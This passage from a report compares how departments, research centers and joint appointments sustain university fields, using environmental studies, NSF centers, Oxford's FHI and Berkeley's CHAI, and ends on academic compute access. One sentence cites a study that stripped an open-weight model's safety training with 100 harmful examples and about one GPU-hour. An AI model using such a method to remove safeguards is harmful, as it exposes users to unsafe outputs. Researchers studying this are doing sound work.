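In 2009 the university took a different approach and built a College of the Environment from existing units. It combined the forestry college, the school of marine affairs, the departments of atmospheric sciences and of earth and space sciences, several centers, and the Program on the Environment. The new college started with 128 faculty members, 900 students and $33 million in outside grants and contracts, according to the University of Washington. Private donors added $10 million for endowed professorships, student support and programs. Even if the university had put all of that money into endowed professorships, a 4 percent payout would have paid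 for only two or three people. The university was already paying the salaries of nearly all the college's professors.

Unlike the institute, the college had departments that hired their own professors, awarded their own degrees and brought in their own grants, so a provost looking for savings would have had to fight several departments at once. Alignment researchers can't easily copy this, because they have no equivalent of a century-old forestry college to convert. The nearest candidates would be existing groups in machine learning, computer security and formal verification. Professors in those groups might see little reason to move, and those who did could continue their earlier work instead of taking up alignment.

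The Program on the Environment has been popular within its college but has gained few posts. It had 479 majors in the fall of 2023, up 61 percent in ten years, and consistently produced between 20 and 28 percent of the college's graduates. To teach its majors, it had a half-time director, three teaching professors, two part-time instructors who had each been there for at least eight years, and temporary instructors hired as needed. Aubrecht, Naish and colleagues (2023), in *Program on the Environment Review*, warned that the program couldn't keep growing with almost the same number of staff.

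The reviewers were more cautious about turning the program into a department. A department could make its own hires and promotions and would have a higher profile. But the reviewers wanted the program to consider whether becoming one would solve its teaching problems, and to develop a stronger intellectual rationale for its scholarship and hiring. They also recommended making the part-time posts full-time without waiting for the outcome of any plan for a department, which seems sensible, since such a plan can take years.

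Being called a college doesn't help a program that has no professors of its own. The University of Florida set up a College of Natural Resources and Environment in the early 1990s with three staff, some graduate fellowships and volunteer professors from other colleges. It could award degrees and choose graduate students, and at first it did well. In 2004, the university's agricultural institute took it over, increased its budget and discussed hiring professors jointly with other units. Then the 2008-2009 recession led to budget cuts. The former college lost the authority to fund students whose advisers worked elsewhere in the university, and the outside professors stopped taking part. Stephen Mulkey, its former director of research, concluded with Vincent and Roberts that the original design had given only "an illusion of autonomy."

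Small colleges can lose a program even more quietly. Pacific University in Oregon created a major in environmental policy, culture and society in 2013 and later cut it, partly because professors were retiring and resources were short, according to The Pacific Index's *The Demise of the ‘Environmental Studies*. A program whose professors all belong to other departments has little claim to a replacement when one of them retires.

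### Stanford's billion-dollar school

In September 2022, Stanford University opened the Doerr School of Sustainability, its first new school in more than seventy years. The venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife, Ann, gave $1.1 billion for it. Like Washington, Stanford started with existing programs, including its school of earth sciences and its institutes for energy and the environment, but it also planned to add about 60 professors over ten years. If Stanford invested the entire gift, a 4 percent payout would provide $44 million a year, enough to pay 60 professors and many of their students and assistants. The school therefore didn't have to depend on other departments to lend it people.

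Despite the gift, the school faced a dispute over money when its first dean, Arun Majumdar, told the *New York Times* that it would accept donations from fossil fuel companies. Students, professors and alumni objected in an open letter, arguing that the companies had obstructed action on climate change and would use the school to improve their reputations and influence its research. Majumdar defended the decision, saying that some of the companies wanted to diversify and become part of the solution, and that the school should be open to working with them.

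For some engineering research, he had a good case. Oil companies know a great deal about pumping fluids underground, for instance, and researchers who want to store carbon dioxide there could use the help. His argument is less convincing for research on whether governments should restrict oil and gas, where the companies have much to lose from one of the answers. A university could try to separate the two, but the same professors sometimes do both. (How such money affects published research comes later in the report.)

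Oil and gas companies were already supporting energy research at Stanford before Majumdar's school existed. A university that builds a school out of existing units gets their professors quickly, but it also gets their sponsors and habits. Forestry schools had a similar problem with timber companies.

Frontier labs could use the dean's argument to justify paying for alignment research, and it would be stronger coming from them because they control the models that many researchers need. That control also means that a large gift from someone else wouldn't make an alignment school fully independent of the labs, whereas Stanford could study the climate without an oil company's permission.

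### Grants and tuition

Government support for environmental research proved vulnerable too. In April 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department ended nearly $4 million in funding for climate research at Princeton University, saying that some of the work promoted exaggerated climate threats. Princeton did this research with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather and ocean agency. One of the founding units of Washington's college was a joint institute with the same agency, so a school with many tenured professors can still contain groups that depend on one federal funder.

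Cuts like these fall first on research staff whose salaries come from grants. An undergraduate program funded by tuition is less exposed, although its teachers may suffer if their home departments lose money. Student demand is probably the main reason environmental studies survived where it controlled few posts. At Washington, the university closed an institute with 60 majors and within two years offered a new program to the same kind of student.

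But student demand mostly preserved the teaching. The Program on the Environment is now solely an undergraduate program, and its reviewers found that rising enrollment left its teachers less time and energy for scholarship. An alignment program that relied on student demand could draw large classes for decades and produce hardly any alignment research.

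## Do departments last longer than centers?

Departments probably last longer than centers, but the evidence is indirect. Several studies have followed university centers after their main grant ended, but none followed departments for comparison. Most of the centers that completed their grants were still open years later, usually with less money.

A department is hard to close because its costs and duties are long-term. The university pays the department's tenured professors, and someone has to teach its students next year, even if nobody wins a grant. When a professor retires, the others ask for a replacement in the same subject. To close the department, a university has to end its degrees and move or dismiss tenured people, who will resist.

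At a center, the researchers on soft money leave when the main grant ends, which makes it harder to win the next one. Fewer grants bring in less overhead, so a dean who is short of money or office space has less reason to keep the center. Its professors can go back to their departments, and few people are left to object. A new director or dean can start the same decline while the grants are still coming in. (The next section covers Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.)

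Jacobs's *In Defense of Disciplines* (2013) discusses the social theorist Stephen Turner's view that a discipline needs an internal labor market, in which universities normally fill a post with someone trained in that subject. Turner calls disciplines cartels because they exclude other applicants, but he also sees an advantage in having people with the same training judge each other's work. Interdisciplinary programs lack such a market, and Turner thinks this is why they "so often fail."

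Jacobs points out that a field first has to persuade many universities to open a department, which favors broad subjects. In 2009, more than 850 American colleges and universities offered degrees in physics, but only 87 offered them in astronomy and another 32 in astrophysics. A college can do without an astronomy department, even though astronomy is an old and respected science. The same is probably true of alignment. Alignment might still share a department with another field, since joint departments are common even for physics.

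### What happened when the grants ended

The best data come from the Engineering Research Centers, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding in 1985. Each center brought together several branches of engineering and some industrial partners. NSF funded each center for ten or eleven years and then expected it to support itself. Williams and Lewis (2010), in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, surveyed the directors of all 33 centers that had completed this funding, and 26 replied. They found that 27 centers (82 percent) were still active and counted the other six as disbanded, although their list shows that one of the six, at MIT, had merged into a successor.

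The older centers did much worse than the average. Fourteen had started between 1985 and 1988 and lost their NSF funding between 1995 and 2000. Only eight of these were still active in 2010, or nine if the merger at MIT counts as survival. All 19 of the later centers were active, but most had been without NSF funding for five years or less. Time may not fully explain the difference, because many of the early centers had counted on a second NSF award and only three won one.

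The directors gave several reasons for the closures. Some centers ran out of money, and some universities wanted fewer centers. One university broke a promise to share royalties from its center's spin-off companies. The semiconductor industry also cut its support for university research on silicon.

More than 80 percent of the surviving centers had less money than before, and two were down to one or two professors. The median budget was about $2 million a year, whereas NSF alone had at times paid a center more than $4 million. Most centers also took on more short-term, applied projects as they came to rely on industry, and basic research was among the hardest things to keep funded. An alignment center that replaced a foundation's money with contracts from frontier labs could likewise survive but do little independent alignment research.

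A second NSF program, the Industry/University Cooperative Research Centers, gives each center far less money and relies on companies' membership fees. *Research Center Sustainability and Survival* (Gray, Tornatzky and colleagues, 2012) reports on follow-up interviews with 70 centers whose NSF funding had ended. Over three-quarters were still running a year later, and about two-thirds at the time of the study. Some had lasted 20 to 25 years without the program's money.

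A center was more likely to survive if it had completed its first NSF award, had a large budget when the funding ended, and reached that point when American companies were spending heavily on research. Together these factors explained only half the variation. Gray and colleagues also examined four failed centers closely and found problems such as poor planning for a new director and universities withdrawing support. By contrast, a center at Villanova University recovered after its founding director died. His successor won the university's support and moved the center toward contract research for individual companies.

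NSF's Science and Technology Centers, which do more basic research, may have fared worse. NSF meant them to last 11 years, according to the National Academies. Purdue University's *What happens to STCs*, a set of informal notes apparently from about 2018, covers the websites of 11 centers that started in 2002 or 2005-06. Most showed little or no recent activity. A Berkeley center on computer security had posted no updates since 2015, and the site of a center on atmospheric modeling displayed only "It works!" These centers look much less healthy than the engineering ones, though members of a group with a dead website may have continued under another name.

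### The centers that don't answer

Surveys of former centers tend to overstate survival because a closed center often has no director to reply. Gray and colleagues report that in 2005, NSF staff tried to reach 16 Engineering Research Centers five years after their funding had ended. All eight that supplied data were still operating. Of the others, one had closed, one referred the staff to its website, and six never replied. The survival rate for the 16 centers could therefore have been anywhere from about half to over 90 percent.

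The surveys also leave out centers that failed early. Heppenheimer reported in The Scientist that NSF would review the first six engineering centers in their third year and phase out those that did badly. By 2009, NSF had funded 54 centers; 33 had completed their funding and 15 were still receiving it. The remaining six presumably lost their funding early. If none of them survived, including them lowers the survival rate from 82 to 69 percent. In the industry/university program, 12 percent of centers left before the end of their first five-year award and another 26 percent left before completing ten years, though a few left by choice to seek other funding.

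Even the centers that failed had first won a national competition. A typical university center, founded with one gift or a professor's grants, never had to, so it is probably less likely to last than the centers in these figures.

### Sunset reviews

Some universities require centers to regularly justify their existence. At the University of California, a research unit that spans several campuses closes automatically at the end of each five-year term unless it asks for a review. After 15 years, it has a sunset review, where it must make a new case for continuing and explain what would happen if it closed. The university can let the unit continue, require changes or close it, and normally allows a closing unit an extra year to wind up.

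Each campus opens and closes its own smaller units. UC Santa Cruz's *Organized Research Unit (ORU) Review Process* calls for a review at least every five years. The review at 15 years and all later ones are sunset reviews. UC San Diego's *ORU Policies and Procedures* defines a research unit as a "non-permanent academic unit." Universities review departments too, but they don't usually expect a department to justify its existence every five years.

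A center with good grants and a persuasive director will probably pass its review. Reviews are riskier for a center that is between grants or has just lost its founder. They also take time, because even a successful center has to collect staff numbers, publications and budgets and write a case for itself.

### Two departments, one professor

In an evenly split joint appointment, each department pays half the salary and expects half a normal teaching load. Tenure is harder to divide, so some universities give one department the main responsibility for it. At the University of Virginia, a professor appointed in two departments needs a tenure vote in both, but a single committee with members from each prepares the case. Both departments also vote on a single joint review in the third year. This makes it harder for them to give the candidate contradictory advice for six years, though they can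 still disagree about tenure.

The evidence on workload is mostly indirect. WISELI's *Results from the 2010 Study of Faculty Worklife at UW-Madison* covers 1,189 professors at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. On average they served on 2.9 departmental committees, and 60 percent thought their workload was too heavy. A joint appointee who did an average share of committee work in each of two departments would sit on almost six committees. The survey can't show whether this happens, because it asked people with several departments to answer only for the one where they spent the most time.

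In the same survey, 46 percent said their department recognized and rewarded interdisciplinary research very or extremely well, while 21 percent said it did so a little or not at all. For someone with a joint appointment, a single department that gives such work little or no recognition could cause trouble at tenure. This happened to the professor hired by J. Timmons Roberts's environmental program, until the provost overturned the vote.

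Bloom, Curran and Brint, in *Interdisciplinary Cluster Hiring Initiatives in U.S. Research Universities*, cite a 2016 study of Stanford that found mixed results on promotion and retention. Some professors hired into interdisciplinary teams gained tenure at a lower rate than those hired by departments in the usual way, and others were more likely to leave. The form of the appointment may not be the cause, because the people who take such jobs may differ from other professors, for example by doing slower or riskier research.

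### Hiring a group at once

Cluster hiring extends the same idea to a group. A university picks a theme and hires several professors, typically three to eight, to work on it from different departments. Wisconsin-Madison pioneered this in the late 1990s and went on to hire nearly 150 people in 48 clusters, according to Urban Universities for HEALTH, whose report *Faculty Cluster Hiring for Diversity and Institutional Climate* The Chronicle of Higher Education summarized. A university could hire an alignment cluster of, for example, two machine-learning researchers, a statistician and a philosopher without asking any department to give up more than one or two posts.

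Bloom and colleagues surveyed professors hired this way and got 199 usable replies from 20 universities, a response rate of 39 percent. They found that many clusters were loosely organized and that members usually spent little time working together. Members were more satisfied with the collaboration if their cluster had a common research agenda, someone who could explain one subject's ideas to people from another, and adequate laboratory space. Professors who had already left were probably harder to reach, so the survey may make the clusters look somewhat better than they were.

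Interdisciplinary programs can also disappear quickly. Duke University launched 13 in the early 1990s, and only two remained five years later. Tenured professors hired for a theme would normally keep their jobs after it ended, but they would have less reason to keep working on it.

Department heads and deans can resent sharing posts they expected to control, as Inside Higher Ed notes. Critics complain that clusters give administrators too much say over research, according to UC Riverside (2020). For alignment, that might be an advantage at first, because a provost who cares about AI risk could pay for posts that no department would have chosen. The next provost might prefer quantum computing, but couldn't easily take back the tenured posts.

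### What to put in writing

The ERC Association, which publishes advice for Engineering Research Centers, recommends asking the university for permanent support in years four to six, while people are still excited about the center. Reaching an agreement can take a year or more, and the center may have to renegotiate if administrators change. The association advises getting the agreement in writing because people easily misunderstand spoken promises.

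For a joint post in alignment, the agreement could cover:

- which kinds of publication count toward tenure, and who sits on the committee
- the total teaching and committee work across both departments
- who pays the center's share of the salary if the center closes
- whether the next holder of the post must also work on alignment

The last of these is easy to forget because it won't matter for decades, but it is the only one that keeps the post in the field after the first professor retires.

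An agreement can't make colleagues admire the work, and it gives limited protection when the whole university is short of money. The University of Maryland's Systems Research Center was one of the first six Engineering Research Centers (ERCs) funded by the NSF. When that funding ended, it became an institute with its own line in the state budget, and professors still sought joint appointments there. Even so, the ERC Association reports that it often took a larger share of cuts than the departments in its college. Its staff shrank over a decade, and it had to keep explaining its purpose to the university.

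### The case against departments

Durability is a drawback if a department keeps the wrong things going. In 1969, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that departments behave like tribes and pull their members toward a few central topics. Ambitious scholars learn which problems their colleagues respect and which journals publish work on them. They neglect subjects at the edges of the field, even ones that matter to the public. An alignment department could narrow in the same way if it hired only people who favored the methods popular when it opened, since many of the professors it hired in 2027 would still be there in the 2050s.

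Jacobs thinks this picture is wrong about how departments behave. He argues that scholars like to make their names on famous problems and that their disciplines compete for new territory. One of his examples is education, which psychologists, sociologists, economists and others all study. The Wisconsin survey gives his view some support, since professors there collaborated with an average of 3.5 colleagues outside their own department and 2.1 inside it. The economists and statisticians who won alignment grants in 2026 also fit his account, but money helped to attract them and could later attract them to something else.

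His defense of disciplines isn't an argument for a department of alignment, though. His example is AIDS research, where some people develop drugs and others predict how the epidemic will spread. They need to know about each other's work, but he doubts that a department of AIDS studies would be the best solution, since conferences, review articles and research centers may be enough. He also notes that schools of education have brought the relevant subjects together for a century without solving the problems of education, though it's hard to know how much worse things would be without them. On this view, alignment researchers would do better to stay in established departments and use a center to meet.

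Even if departments last longer, universities may not be willing to create many for alignment. Brint, Proctor and colleagues (2012) found in *The Market Model and the Growth and Decline of Academic Fields* that fields became better established between 1980 and 2000 where student demand grew and donors were interested. Alignment has some donors, but there is little sign of mass student demand.

Another advantage of centers is that they can close. Some directors of engineering centers told Williams and Lewis that certain centers matured early and then declined, while others were still doing leading work when NSF's money ran out. Closing a center that has declined frees money and space for something better. If researchers find that a whole approach to alignment doesn't work, a center can let the project end and hire different people for the next one. A department would have to persuade its professors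 to change subjects or wait for them to retire. This flexibility leaves the center's researchers with less job security.

### Six researchers or three professors

Suppose one university opens a center with a tenured director and a five-year grant that pays six full-time researchers. Another spends its own money on three tenured joint posts in alignment. The Wisconsin professors spent 32 percent of their working time on research. At that rate, the three joint appointees together do about as much research as one full-time researcher, and the center does more than six times as much as they do while its grant lasts.

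In year six, if the center finds no new money, the six researchers leave and only the director remains, spending a third of each working week on research. The three professors carry on as before and now do three times as much research as the center. At that rate, they would need another 42 years to match the center's total.

But this calculation leaves out students. The average Wisconsin professor advised 5.6 graduate or professional students, so three professors might train about 17 at a time if they could pay for them. The center's researchers might also help with students, but most couldn't promise to stay until a student finished. A center with several funders would also do better than this one. NSF supplied only a third to a half of an engineering center's money, and if the lost grant had paid for half of the six salaries, three researchers could stay.

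The center is clearly better for urgent work over the next five years. The joint posts are better for training people and for keeping someone who can criticize a frontier lab in 2040, as long as the professors stay interested in alignment.

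## What happened to the first university centers on AI risk?

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), one of the first academic groups to study the risks of advanced AI, closed in April 2024 with much of its largest grant unspent. It was an exception, since university centers usually decline when their main grant runs out. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and two centers at Cambridge stayed open after FHI closed, although they don't all do much alignment research.

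### Nineteen years at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but until 2016 about 60 percent of its funding came through an interdisciplinary school that Martin had paid for. Anders Sandberg, one of its first three researchers, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He recalls that in the early years the group sometimes did less relevant research to pay the bills and fit in with the academics around it.

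AI wasn't the main subject at first. In 2009, Bostrom began a book on existential risks, meaning threats that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The chapter on AI grew into its own book, *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. By then FHI had hired two researchers to work on technical AI safety. Others followed, including Jan Leike, who after leaving helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers.

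Donors gave much more after the book. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the donation behind the second grant was the largest in the faculty's history at the time. FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. By Ough's account, it had outgrown the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers.

In 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring and raising money, with some exceptions. By June 2022, the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. In January 2023, its director, Nick Bostrom, apologized for a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to publish it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it didn't consider him a racist. A few months later, the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew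 the remaining staff's contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, heard the news from a university IT worker who wanted him to return his computer. FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

The faculty could close FHI this way because the institute hired people on two- or three-year contracts. Sandberg counts these contracts among the reasons for the institute's success. They let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates, and it offered an extension to only about 30 percent of them. But Oxford would have found it much harder to close an institute with several permanent posts.

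### Whose fault was it?

Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy." FHI's administrators once needed 308 emails to get a small grant released after the funder and the university had both approved it. FHI also found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. Ough gives a more serious example. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI and was offered philanthropic money to extend it worldwide. He wanted to hire outside software engineers, but accepting the grant proved too difficult for the university, and the expansion never happened.

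Some former staff put more of the blame on FHI itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and traveled without risk assessments. After they forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, the faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, which, according to FHI staff, was badly received.

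Sandberg concedes much of this. He thinks FHI invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. He advises anyone starting a similar institute to find friendly local people who can translate between the institute and the university.

The two explanations are compatible. The faculty's staff presumably also had to deal with many of those 308 emails, for an institute that did little for them. Philosophers mostly judge each other by papers in prestigious journals, but FHI's former assistant director Niel Bowerman told Ough that FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. More money probably made the conflict worse, because each new grant and employee meant more work for the same administrators. FHI might have done well to spend some of the £13.3 million on extra administrators for the faculty, if Oxford and the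 funder had agreed.

Damage to FHI's reputation is a weaker explanation, at least for how the trouble started. The email became public more than two years after the freeze began. The cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had planned to give heavily to research like FHI's, collapsed in late 2022, also well after it began. Both scandals may have made people at Oxford less willing to rescue the institute. Many universities restricted hiring in 2020 because of the pandemic, which could explain part of the freeze. But the pandemic hardly explains why FHI couldn't raise money either, or why the restrictions lasted for years.

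Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. In a three-sentence statement, it said that it regularly considers how best to organize research, that it had decided to close FHI after doing so, and that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. It sent Ough the same statement when he asked detailed questions. Oxford hasn't contradicted Bostrom's report that the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and that the email played no part.

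It remains unclear why the faculty froze FHI's fundraising and what happened to the unspent part of the £13.3 million. Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from people who worked at FHI, and even Ough's magazine receives money from FHI's largest funder. The faculty's files might make FHI look much worse, or might show that the faculty had no good reason for what it did.

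FHI's senior staff tried to save it. They discussed hiring a chief executive to take over management from Bostrom, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving the university altogether. But they were reluctant to give up the Oxford name.

FHI's largest team, which studied AI policy, had already left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2025, GovAI had a new London office and took in its largest-ever group of year-long visitors. Independence evidently suited it better, though policy research needs much less computing power than most alignment experiments.

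### A friendlier host at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley had a big advantage in its founder, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks and had chaired the university's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center. It considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of comparable seniority, and hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would help establish AI safety as part of machine learning. It gave even odds that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

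In 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years, or about $2.4 million a year. That was a little over twice the annual amount of the first grant, but only a third of the $7 million a year that Russell thought the center could eventually use. By June 2022, CHAI had received more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy and about $900,000 from two smaller philanthropic funds, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*.

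The second grant was due to end in about 2026, and it isn't clear what has replaced it. The latest annual report on CHAI's website is Russell's *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (2023), which covers the year to May 2023. The center then relied on gifts and had only just held its first government-funded workshop. It may have found new donors without announcing them, or be spending its earlier funding more slowly than planned.

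CHAI's professors don't depend on the center for their jobs. CHAI's *Our People* still lists seven of the eight professors who were part of the plan in 2016, all with posts in departments at Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan or Princeton. The list is weak evidence of what they do now, because some of the biographies are years out of date, including one that describes a psychologist's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. Two assistant professors on the list mainly study health, inequality and human behavior. Russell became the first director of another Berkeley center, on ethics and science, in 2022, and CHAI's executive director is also interim head of an international AI safety association, according to FAR.AI's *Mark Nitzberg*.

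CHAI's students published 32 papers in the year to May 2023. In one project, its researchers beat a Go program far stronger than any human by using a strategy that no human player would fall for. Four students finished doctorates that year. Andrea Bajcsy became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, Paria Rashidinejad stayed at Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher, Michael Dennis joined DeepMind, and Adam Gleave founded FAR.AI, which does AI safety research outside the big labs. Four people are too few to show a trend, but CHAI clearly wasn't only training researchers for frontier labs.

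### A charity that does the hiring

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity outside the university, does some hiring of the kind that caused so much trouble at FHI. A donor gives money to BERI, which hires an engineer or event organizer to work with CHAI, so the university doesn't have to create a post or put anyone on its payroll.

In July 2017, BERI received $403,890 for contractors, part-time employees and its own core staff, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017). BERI had already helped CHAI with its website and events. Open Philanthropy's impression was that universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. After talking to professors and students, it recommended another $250,000 for machine-learning engineers to work with CHAI. It later granted $500,000 over two years for interns'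 stipends, software and compute. BERI also employs Russell's executive assistant.

These three grants total about $1.15 million, roughly a fifteenth of what Open Philanthropy gave CHAI directly. That seems a modest price for avoiding a lot of paperwork. A charity like BERI could have staffed Kulveit's forecasting project, which needed outside engineers quickly. BERI has since received small grants to support groups at other universities, including one at Oxford.

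An arrangement like this works best for temporary jobs. BERI can't make anyone a professor, and Berkeley has no obligation to keep BERI's employees if the charity runs out of money. The arrangement also gave CHAI little protection against losing its main funder, because the same funder was paying for both CHAI and BERI.

### Cambridge and the Global Priorities Institute

Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped start Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and was its first executive director. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. Russell's share of that money was about $1.5 million over ten years. If the whole grant ran for that long, it provided about £1 million a year and should be ending around now. The Leverhulme Centre had a new executive director in 2026, which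 suggests it expects to continue.

Neither Cambridge center concentrates on alignment. The older one covers many kinds of existential risk. The Leverhulme Centre has programs on trust in AI, on justice and the stories people tell about AI, and on different kinds of intelligence. For the last of these, it once ran a competition that gave AI systems tests designed for animals. Its subject was broad from the beginning, so it didn't drift away from alignment. This breadth may have helped it find allies across the university, but it also means that Cambridge could keep both centers for decades without supporting much alignment research.

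Oxford's Global Priorities Institute is a closer comparison to FHI because it belonged to the same faculty and also studied very large questions. It had survived the faculty's bureaucracy when Ough wrote about FHI's closure, and he describes it as less zany than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. Oxford's philosophers evidently didn't object to every institute of this kind. But outlasting FHI didn't make it safe, since FHI had spent 15 years in the faculty before the freeze.

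### Quarrels with the neighbors

FHI's history suggests that a center needs good relations with its host. Muehlhauser describes two young fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, that had a related problem with neighboring sciences. Cryonics preserves people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology would use tiny machines to build things atom by atom. Both have had devoted advocates for decades but little funding or scientific attention.

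In both cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, the early advocates courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed established scientists. Those scientists, cryobiologists and chemists respectively, resented the attention the advocates got, and some wrongly believed that it had brought the advocates a lot of money. They then tried to keep the newcomers out. According to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, and changed the rules of their professional societies to stop cryonicists from joining. The U.S. government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Eric Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology, in favor of more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

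Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether this hostility made much difference, since the fields may have stayed small because their main claims are doubtful. Alignment is now less speculative than either field, because researchers can run experiments on existing models. So the comparison is useful mainly as a warning about how such quarrels begin.

FHI, which later employed Drexler as a senior researcher, was also fond of publicity, but it worked harder to win over scientists in the neighboring field. It produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. When AI researchers doubted there was any real science in AI safety, FHI's members began to publish at AI conferences. This seems to have helped, as several of them later worked on safety at the leading labs. Alignment research kept growing even as FHI's relations with Oxford's philosophers worsened.

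Hostility from neighboring disciplines can deprive a young field of recruits and respectability, but a hostile host can close an institute even when its field is doing well. CHAI's host department at Berkeley also represented its most important neighboring discipline, and a former chair of that department ran the center. CHAI's survival fits this explanation. However, CHAI also differed from the institute that closed in its university and type of organization, and it had BERI to handle some of the awkward hiring, so one closure isn't enough to separate these causes.

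Alignment researchers can't always stay on good terms with the frontier labs, because some researchers have to report problems with the labs' products. The cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only company that supplied suitable storage vessels, and the cryonicists had to build their own. If alignment researchers fell out with a frontier lab, building their own frontier model would be much harder than building a storage vessel.

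## Can university researchers get the computing power and the models they need?

University alignment researchers can usually get enough chips for small experiments, and some can get enough for fairly large ones. Access to the models that frontier labs keep private is much harder to get, because money alone doesn't buy it. Chips and model access are separate needs, and a researcher visiting a lab may need only the access, because the lab already has chips.

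### What different kinds of alignment research need

Theorists can manage with ordinary computers.

To study a model's behavior, a researcher can send it questions on its maker's servers and pay by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) uses prices for OpenAI's GPT-4o of $5 per million tokens sent and $15 per million tokens generated. At those prices, 10,000 conversations with 1,000 tokens in each direction cost $200. Rare failures cost far more to find. If a model fails on average once in ten million conversations, a researcher could pay $200,000 for ten million of them and still have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no failure. This expense makes Bei Jiang's statistical shortcuts at the University of Alberta attractive.

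Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, so outside the labs they mostly study open-weight models, which anyone can download. They also need enough GPU memory to hold them. Some of the largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters, which take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An A100, a GPU that many universities use, has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 13 of them just to hold such a model.

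Training experiments need the most chips. To find out whether a change in training makes a model more honest, a researcher has to train it at least once with the change and once without it. Several runs of each would be better, because two runs can differ by chance.

Studying an unreleased frontier model mostly takes the lab's permission.

### Four GPUs

The best-known figures on academic computing power come from a small survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which asked university AI researchers in April 2024 what computing power they could use for their own projects. Fifty people from 35 institutions replied, about 60 percent of them doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for renting cloud machines. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's cluster at three out of five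 or lower. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a GPU, and another said waits got much longer before conference deadlines.

The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. But larger studies of published papers found something similar. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, though only about one in six papers reported how many they used. Its survey of 229 lead authors found that almost half of the papers that could be checked had used more GPUs than the published version reported, often because some experiments were left out.

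Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected hardware details from papers at three leading conferences on language technology. The median paper that reported its hardware in 2025 used about as much processing speed as four A100 GPUs provide, nearly 14 times the 2020 median, mainly because researchers had newer chips. The computing power used to train notable AI models has grown much faster. It has doubled roughly every five months, according to Allen and Taufer (2026) in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, a rate that amounts to about 4,000-fold growth in five years.

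Computing resources vary widely between universities, which averages don't show. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only four GPUs in a desktop computer. Swiss universities, by contrast, were about to share 10,000 H100s, a more powerful type of GPU. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users of university computing.

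### What four GPUs can do in a year

Four GPUs running nonstop for a year provide 35,040 GPU-hours (4 × 24 × 365). Most of the survey's respondents couldn't keep four GPUs for a whole year, so this is closer to an upper limit than to a typical budget.

Four GPUs are plenty for some alignment experiments. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) undid the safety training of an open-weight model with only 100 harmful examples and about one GPU-hour. A researcher with four GPUs could repeat an experiment of that size thousands of times, with different models and kinds of safety training.

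Training a model from scratch is much slower. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps of Pythia, a family of small open language models, and estimated how long a full run would take on four A100s after careful tuning.

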